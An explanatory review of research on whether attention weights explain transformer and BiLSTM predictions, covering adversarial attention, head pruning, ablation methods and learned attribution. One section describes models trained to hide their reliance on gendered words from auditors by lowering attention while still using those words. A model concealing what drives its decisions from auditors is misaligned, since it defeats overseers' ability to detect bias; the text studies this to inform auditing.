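The simple network did better with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that trained attention picks out words that are useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on the weights. The BiLSTM processed the whole text before computing them, so the weights could pick out useful words for another network while the BiLSTM's own vectors held the same information at nearly every position.

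The adversarial weights in the last row come from the remaining test, which answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection. They trained a second BiLSTM to match the first one's predictions while attending differently, by minimising

loss = TVD(ŷ₂, ŷ₁) − λ · KL(α₂ ‖ α₁)

TVD is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, and KL measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. A larger λ puts more emphasis on attending differently. Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace searched for, the new weights come from a single set of parameters that has to work on every text.

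On IMDb with λ = 0.001, the second model's attention weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original ones, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its predicted probabilities differed from the first model's by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902. When the simple network used these weights, its score fell to 0.700. So a BiLSTM can predict well while attending to words that are of little use on their own, although ordinary training leads it to attend to more useful ones.

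Attention was harder to change on the diabetes task. With the same λ, the second model's F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690, below the score for uniform attention. A smaller λ kept F1 at 0.775, but the divergence was then only 0.409.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though not as easy as the search on single texts had suggested. They say this should make researchers hesitate if they want "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. They defend using attention as a plausible explanation and testing whether it is informative on a given task.

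### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little attention on chosen words while still using those words to make predictions. This is a more practical worry than adversarial weights on a single text, since someone could deploy such a model and show an auditor its real attention weights.

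One task was to tell from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men. Pruthi and colleagues strengthened the link by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

where a is the total attention on gendered words such as "she" and "Mr". With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if half of the attention goes to these words and 0.01 if 1% does. For BERT, they penalised the attention that [CLS] gave to the gendered words and averaged the penalty over the heads. The table shows the results for λ = 1.

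| Model | Accuracy without gendered words (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Ordinary attention on gendered words (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Attention on gendered words with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over word vectors | 93.8 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | Under 0.01 |
| BERT-base | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | Under 0.001 |

With the penalty, all three models stayed more accurate than models that never saw the gendered words, so they must still have been using those words. A second version for BERT applied the penalty to whichever head attended most to these words, in case an auditor checked the heads one at a time, and the result was much the same.

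The models got round the penalty in different ways. A BiLSTM can pass information from "she" to neighbouring positions before attention is applied. On another task, identifying the gender of a person in a biography, Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on pronouns to exactly zero after training, and the BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time. The model that applies attention directly to word vectors cannot pass information between positions beforehand, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead learned very long vectors for the pronouns. If a word's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.005, a vector 100 times as long makes the same contribution.

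To stop information from gendered words reaching BERT's prediction through other words, they had blocked attention between the two groups in every layer. Only [CLS] could attend to both. They did not determine how BERT kept its accuracy with this restriction.

They then showed three graduate students highlighted biographies and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students saw 50 examples from each of three BiLSTMs, all of which were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. They said gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the model with ordinary attention and none of those from the penalised model. They also rated how well the highlighting captured what drove the predictions, giving ordinary attention an average of 3.00 out of 4 and the penalised model 2.67. Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method also hid the influence of gender, but the students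 gave them only 1.00 because the weights tended to highlight a single uninformative word. The penalised model's highlighting was more believable because it moved to relevant words such as "medicine".

Three students are a very small sample, but the experiment with the models doesn't depend on them. That experiment shows that low attention to gendered words is no evidence that a model ignores gender, at least if the developer had a motive to hide it. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such concealment. An auditor would do better to remove or exchange the gendered words and compare the predictions, which is how Pruthi and colleagues showed that their models relied on gender.

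### Does the answer depend on the task?

Most of these experiments concern the classification of single texts, where attention may matter least. Vashishth and colleagues, whose work Bibal and colleagues summarise, found that altering the learned weights substantially reduced performance on translation and on tasks that involve a pair of texts, but hardly affected it on single-text tasks. They concluded that attention does explain a model's behaviour on tasks that depend on it.

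Experiments by Pruthi and colleagues limit this conclusion. They trained a recurrent model to reverse a sequence of tokens, so that exactly one input token determines each output token. With ordinary attention, that token received 94.1% of the weight and accuracy was 100%. With the penalty, it received 0.01% of the weight and accuracy was still 99.8%. A model with uniform attention reached only 88.1%. Attention was therefore useful, but the model didn't need to attend to the token it was copying. In some runs it attended one or two positions away, presumably because the encoder had moved the information there.

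Changing the attention reduced performance more in English-to-German translation. A strong penalty cut the attention on corresponding words from 20.6% to 1.1% and lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 20.6. A weaker penalty cut the attention to 7.0% and lowered the score only to 23.7.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the dispute comes from different ideas of what an explanation is for. Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers count a plausible account of a decision as an explanation even if it isn't faithful. By that standard, attention can still explain a prediction even if other weights would give the same one. But only human judges can say whether a heatmap is plausible, and Jain and Wallace hadn't consulted any.

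According to Bibal and colleagues, people who judged whether the three most attended words were relevant to a prediction agreed closely with one another. In another study, the attention of recurrent models matched fairly well with the words that people highlighted themselves. These results support the view that attention looks plausible to people, but they can't tell from a heatmap whether the model used the highlighted words, as the students who trusted the penalised model show.

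Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that developers usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that saliency methods are already designed to find this out. These methods trace the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step of it. Like attention weights, they give one number per word, and many of them take little more computation.

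Saliency in this sense differs from sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Suppose a model's output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. The output is more sensitive to x₁, since the gradients are 3 and 1, but x₁ contributes 0.3 to the output and x₂ contributes 2. These contributions can be found by multiplying each gradient by its input, or by setting each input to zero in turn and measuring how much the output drops.

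In a real network, the methods agree less closely. Neely and colleagues compared attention with several saliency methods in BiLSTMs and DistilBERT and, according to Bibal and colleagues, found only slight agreement among any of them. This weakens the one part of Jain and Wallace's case that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted, because a low correlation with gradients is less of a problem for attention if the alternatives also disagree with one another. Bastings and Filippova also acknowledge that removing a word can create an input unlike anything in the training data, and that a list of scores can't show how words interact.

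Attention weights are also never negative, so a heatmap can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested nine explanation methods for this error. They replaced or removed the input that each method rated most important. They counted a violation if the method had given that input a positive score but the model became more confident in its original answer after the change. Raw attention did worst across their models, which included two transformers that answer questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which supplies a sign, reduced the problem considerably.

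This test would catch the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

### Which arguments apply to BERT and GPT-2

Bibal and colleagues noted in 2022 that few contributions to the dispute dealt with models that have several heads per layer. In 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* still described the question as open, with no definitive theoretical support for either side. Some of the arguments depend on features of BiLSTMs, but others apply at least as well to transformers.

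Mixing is also a problem in BERT and GPT-2, because their later layers attend to vectors that combine information from several words. The mixing is probably less complete than in the BiLSTMs, where attending to almost any position would work. Brunner and colleagues could usually recover the original word from BERT's last-layer vectors, so it still matters which position a late head attends to.

The finding that very different weights give the same prediction applies less directly to GPT-2. A binary classifier produces a single number, whereas GPT-2 scores 50,257 possible next tokens, and weights that preserve one token's score may change many others. Changing a head also affects the queries, keys and values of later layers. But other heads in GPT-2 may supply the same information, so a prediction could stay the same after a large change in one head, for reasons unrelated to the BiLSTM results.

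Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention weights can't explain how a model performs a task if the task doesn't need them. In a transformer, this applies to each layer separately. In the experiment on reflexive pronouns in BERT, for example, uniform attention reduced accuracy in layers 4 and 5 but made little difference in the other layers tested. Heatmaps from those other layers therefore can't explain how BERT performs the task.

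Their objection to artificial weights also has some force against Timkey and Linzen's test of the subject heads, which imposed an attention pattern that GPT-2 might never compute. It has much less force against the pronoun swaps by Vig and colleagues, because the model does produce those weights for a text that differs by one word.

Grimsley and colleagues went further and argued that attention can't be a causal explanation at all, because nobody can change it while keeping the rest of the network constant. This requirement seems too strict, because changing a head's weights leaves everything computed before them unchanged, and the changes that follow are the effect the experiment is meant to measure. However, this effect depends on both the weights and the vectors they multiply, so the same change in attention can have a large effect in one text and none in another.

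The dispute mostly doesn't affect the earlier findings about grammar, because it concerns what Bibal and colleagues call local explanations, which give the reasons for one prediction. The finding that head 8-10 in BERT usually links direct objects to their verbs is a global claim about the head's behaviour over many sentences. It remains true even if no prediction depends on that head.

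## What happens when heads are removed or redirected

BERT and GPT-2 have many attention heads, unlike most of the classifiers in the dispute over attention as explanation, so researchers can remove some heads and measure how well the model works without them. Three studies from 2019 did this with BERT or translation models. All three found that removing many heads did little harm to performance, and two found that removing certain heads improved the results.

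### Removing heads after training

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the outputs of heads to zero in two trained models. One was BERT-base, trained further on MultiNLI, the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was a large English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer. Its encoder processes the English sentence, and its decoder produces the French one, using a separate set of encoder-decoder heads to draw on the English words.

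Removing heads one at a time changed the BLEU score significantly for only eight of the encoder's 96 heads, and in four of those cases the score rose. The largest fall was 0.53 points, from 36.05. Heads that mattered on one set of texts also tended to matter on a second set from a different source, so the differences between heads weren't just noise.

Michel and colleagues then removed every head except the best one, one layer at a time. In BERT, accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point. In the translation model, the BLEU score also fell little for most layers, but it fell by 13.56 points when they did this to the last layer of encoder-decoder heads.

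To remove heads from all layers at once, they first ranked them by an importance score:

I_h = average of |∂L / ∂ξ_h|

Here L is the loss on one example, and ξ_h is a number, normally 1, that multiplies the output of head h. A head scores highly if a small change in ξ_h would change the loss a lot. When the lowest-scoring heads were removed first, the translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply, so BERT can't lose most of its heads at once, even though it can do without almost any single one.

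The proportion of heads that could be safely removed also depended on the task. BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads when judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

Michel and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller translation model at different stages of training. After one or two passes through the training data, the model's score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep at least 85% of its score. The difference between important and unimportant heads therefore develops during training.

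### Which translation heads survive

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked whether the heads a model needs are also the ones with readable attention patterns. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each with 48 heads in the encoder, and looked for three roles:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time.
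- A syntactic head finds a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the best positional rule.
- A rare-word head attends to the least frequent words in the sentence. Each model had one in its first layer.

They then continued training the Russian model with a gate on each head, a number that multiplies the head's output. The new training objective was

loss = translation loss + λ Σₕ P(gate h is not zero)

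A larger λ closes more gates. Voita and colleagues left the decoder unchanged in this experiment so that it couldn't take over functions from the encoder's heads.

With only 10 of the 48 encoder heads left, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its original score. A model trained on film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, lost only 0.25 BLEU with four heads left. When 17 heads remained, they still covered all the roles Voita and colleagues had identified, and the positional and syntactic heads were removed last.

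This is some of the best evidence that readable attention patterns are useful to a model. However, it is stronger evidence about roles than about particular heads, because the heads changed as training continued. In the smallest models, for example, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) attributes the apparent disagreement between the early studies to whether the other heads stay fixed or can adapt. When they stay fixed, as in the work by Michel and colleagues, there is little connection between how readable a head is and how much it matters. When they can adapt, the remaining heads tend to be readable but may no longer correspond to the original heads.

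Voita and colleagues also applied gates to all the model's heads, then trained new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer:

| Heads left in the whole model | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 (all) | 29.60 | |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The pruned model lost only 0.7 BLEU after being cut from 144 heads to 26, but a new model trained with only those 26 heads did worse. Heads that a trained model no longer needs may still have helped it learn.

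### Disabling attention patterns in BERT

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) disabled heads by giving every token in a text of L tokens the same attention weight, 1/L. A disabled head still moves information, but it sends the same average to every position. The experiment therefore tests the effect of where a head attends, which is closer to what a visualisation displays than removing the head completely.

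Disabling certain heads in BERT-base improved its results on all seven tasks tested from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The model had first been trained further on each task. The best gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a small task similar to MultiNLI.

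The 3.2-point gain on RTE is only about nine more correct answers, because the validation set has 277 examples, and choosing the best result from 12 layers may exaggerate it. But selection can't explain why disabling a head at random also helped on average, both on RTE and on a paraphrase task. *A Primer in BERTology* lists similar gains in translation and summarisation. It mentions attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero during training, as a possible reason why BERT has so many redundant heads.

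Kovaleva and colleagues also tested two heads that, in 473 short sentences, stood out for linking words that belong to the same situation, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head didn't reduce accuracy on any of the tasks, and the researchers concluded that BERT doesn't rely on this information after further training. But the two heads had similar patterns, so when one was disabled, the other may have provided the same information. The tasks may also not require this information.

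On RTE and on a task that rates how similar two sentences are, the models did rely on two other heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4 (counting from 1). Both heads gave high weights to words that appeared in both sentences. Comparing the sentences word by word would be a sensible strategy for these tasks, so here the attention pattern is consistent with the effect of disabling the heads.

### Why a small loss is ambiguous

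*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention weights alone can't show how important a head is, and that researchers have to remove the head and see what changes. But if little changes, there are several possible reasons.

Removing a head may have no effect because another head supplies the same information. If either of two heads can supply enough information for the right answer, removing one does no harm, but removing both makes the model fail. Removing heads one at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant. This redundancy would explain why the models of Michel and colleagues could lose almost any single head, but not most of their heads at once.

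Theoretical work suggests that a model can have specialised heads and still tolerate pruning. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model with H heads and F hidden features to detect. With either of two modified forms of softmax, removing about H − F heads does little harm and leaves roughly one specialised head per feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) makes the same general prediction.

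Alternatively, other components may change what they do once the head is removed, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do. To measure this, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the change in that score when the head's output is replaced. If a head directly adds 2 to the score, but removing this contribution lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5.

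In Pythia-1B and other models, the paper found such compensation for many heads in the later layers, though it was incomplete. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) found that heads in the higher layers of recent language models are typically less important than those in lower layers. That paper suggests that the vectors at different positions become very similar in high layers, which leaves attention nearly uniform. But compensation could also make late heads look less important in a removal test than they are in normal use.

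*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a whole attention layer is removed, another layer partly compensates. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't fully explain backup heads. The paper also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely next token. If they lower it less when attention contributes less, the score could recover without any other head taking over.

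Some studies train a model further with heads masked, so that it can adapt. In *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023), masking the lowest-ranked heads in this way slightly improved the results, perhaps because the model made more use of the remaining heads. This result shows that a model can learn to do without a head, though it may have used the head before.

A small loss can also mean that the test doesn't require the head. Testing on MultiNLI is unlikely to reveal the purpose of a head that completes acronyms, and an average over thousands of examples can hide a large effect on a few. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) pruned GPT-2 small for one narrow task, completing a range of years with a later year. The method kept three of the twelve heads in the first layer and none in the second, but GPT-2 needs some of the discarded heads for other tasks. Head 0 of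 the second layer, for instance, is part of the circuit that completes acronyms.

The same paper reports pruning a larger model for the task with repeated names. Some of the remaining heads promoted the name they attended to and others suppressed it, much as in GPT-2 small.

### Why a large loss is ambiguous too

A large loss may mean that the model needs the information from a head, but it may also mean that the intervention produced a vector that the later layers can't handle. Suppose a head's output has two entries. The first is always 5, and the second is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John". On a "Mary" text, the usual interventions would have these results:

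| Intervention | Output that later layers receive | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | Nothing |
| Zero-ablation | (0, 0) | The constant part and the information about the name both disappear |
| Mean-ablation over equal numbers of both texts | (5, 0) | Only the information about the name disappears |
| Activation patching from a "John" text | (5, −1) | The information now favours the wrong name |

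The later layers have always received a 5 in the first entry, and they may work badly without it. Zero-ablation could then ruin the prediction even in a task where names don't matter. Mean-ablation avoids this problem.

Mean-ablation has weaknesses too. The average, (5, 0), is an output this head never produces. Averaging also keeps whatever the texts have in common, as it may have done in the test of the acronym circuit.

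Patching replaces a head's output with one that the same head produced on another text, although that output may not fit the current text. A single replacement tests only the difference between the two texts, so researchers can use replacements from many texts and average the effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* and *The Hydra Effect* both use replacements from other texts.

The size of an effect also depends on the method. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is three times the second entry, mean-ablation lowers it from 3 to 0, while patching lowers it from 3 to −3. The head looks twice as important in the patching experiment, although the head is the same.

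Zero-ablation tends to exaggerate a head's importance, so it can't explain why Michel and colleagues (2019) found only small losses when they removed single heads. The sharp drop in performance after removing more than 40% of BERT's heads is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from losing so many constant contributions at once. Voita and colleagues (2019) also set heads to zero, but their model could adjust to the missing outputs through further training. One way to check for general damage is to remove the same number of random heads, as Trinley and colleagues did in their study of pronouns.

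### Pushing attention towards function words

Removing a head changes both which tokens it attends to and what information it passes on. In the July 2026 preprint *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights directly. Average attention falls quickly with distance. In GPT-2 small, it is 92% lower for a token 80 places back than for one five places back. Dangal and Shakya wanted to know whether this drop limits what information a model can use, and whether function words (articles, prepositions and, in their definition, punctuation) help carry information over long distances.

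They added a constant δ to the attention score of every function word before softmax:

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + δ·fⱼ)

Here fⱼ is 1 if token j is a function word and 0 otherwise. They applied the change in all heads and layers, with values of δ up to 2.

With δ = 2, attention to function words rose by 16–24%. They report the effects in percentage points of "degradation":

| Model | Repetitions | Effect of the added attention |
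|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Average gain of 1.6 points at 10–30 tokens, average loss of 0.3 points at 40–90 tokens |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Losses of up to 5.03 points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what the model has computed at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive. More attention to a position doesn't help if the information there is the same. As evidence, they inserted commas between words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. However, the commas went where a clause boundary might fall and the content words went anywhere, so the difference may come partly from where they were inserted.

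The evidence for the main conclusion is thin. The rise in attention was verified only at a distance of five tokens, but the claim concerns much longer distances, where the bias may have had less effect. Even at five tokens the rise seems small, since if function words had 30% of the attention in some head, adding 2 to their scores would increase their share to 76%. The results for both LLaMA models come from only two repetitions, and Dangal and Shakya call the harm to LLaMA-3B preliminary. Their formula for degradation also measures the fall in attention with distance, so it isn't clear how directly the table describes the models' predictions.

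Changing every head at once could also hide the effects of individual heads, because it may help some and disrupt others, leaving an average effect close to zero. Vig and colleagues replaced the attention of selected heads with a pattern GPT-2 had produced for a similar text, and this affected which gendered continuation the model preferred.

Dangal and Shakya measured retrieval in a separate experiment, without the added attention. A text stated four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. Random ranking would succeed 25% of the time.

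| Model | Fall in average attention between 5 and 80 tokens (%) | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7 | 58.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7 | 84.0 |

Attention falls least in OPT, which does best, and most in GPT-2, which does worst. This is the order the fall in attention would predict, although they say that OPT's lead over LLaMA-1B is the opposite. Three models of different sizes and designs can't show whether the fall in attention predicts performance.

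A comparison within each model gives their view more support. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, attention fell, but the success rate rose from 35.5% to 58.5% in LLaMA-1B and from 36.0% to 84.0% in OPT. But changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made the task easier.

### Learning which heads to trust

Average attention may be a poor guide to how a model uses its input because it counts every head equally. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) used interventions to learn how informative each head's weights are about that use. Its method, AT2, estimates how much each part of a text influenced a model's response. A part is influential if removing it makes the response less probable.

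The score for a part s, which can be a single token or a whole sentence, is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · Aₕ(s)

Here Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. The coefficients come from a training stage:

1. Take 2,000 examples of a text and the model's response to it.
2. For each example, remove a random half or so of the text 32 times, by preventing every head from attending to those tokens. Record the probability of the original response each time.
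3. Adjust the coefficients until the total score of the parts left in the text correlates as closely as possible with that probability, after a logit transformation.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it has to be done only once. For a new text, AT2 needs only the attention weights from the model's normal run.

With these coefficients, the method can learn to ignore a head that uses the opening sentence as an attention sink. In an invented example, a model answers a question about a football match using one sentence of a report. Head A gives 0.50 of its attention to that sentence and 0.05 to the opening sentence, while head B gives them 0.05 and 0.60. Average attention is 0.275 for the sentence the model used and 0.325 for the opening, so the opening wrongly ranks higher. If training sets the coefficients to 1 for head A and 0 for head B, the scores become 0.50 and 0.05, and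 the sentence the model used ranks first.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with tasks that included summarising news and answering questions. They used rank correlation to measure how well AT2's scores predicted the effects of new random removals. They also measured how much the probability of the response fell when they removed the five highest-scoring parts.

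On both measures, AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients. It did about as well as a method that fits new scores to each text, which takes at least 32 extra runs of the model per text. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions also worked well on the specific tasks, so they probably reflect something stable about the heads.

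Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve the model's answers. In a task where each question came with several passages, only two of them relevant, they kept the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Its answers improved more than when they chose passages by average attention or by the method with 32 extra runs.

Attention weights can therefore predict the effects of an intervention, as long as other interventions have first shown which heads' weights are informative. This is consistent with the finding that a single heatmap is unreliable, because a heatmap doesn't show the head's coefficient. A high coefficient also doesn't mean that the head is causally necessary. AT2 learns from removing parts of the text, not heads, so a head's attention could track the important words while other heads move the information that the model uses.

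The method also adds up the scores of separate parts, so it misses cases where two sentences matter only together. Attention contributes to the probability of every possible next word. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to words relevant to both, and the weights can't show which of those words favoured "cat".
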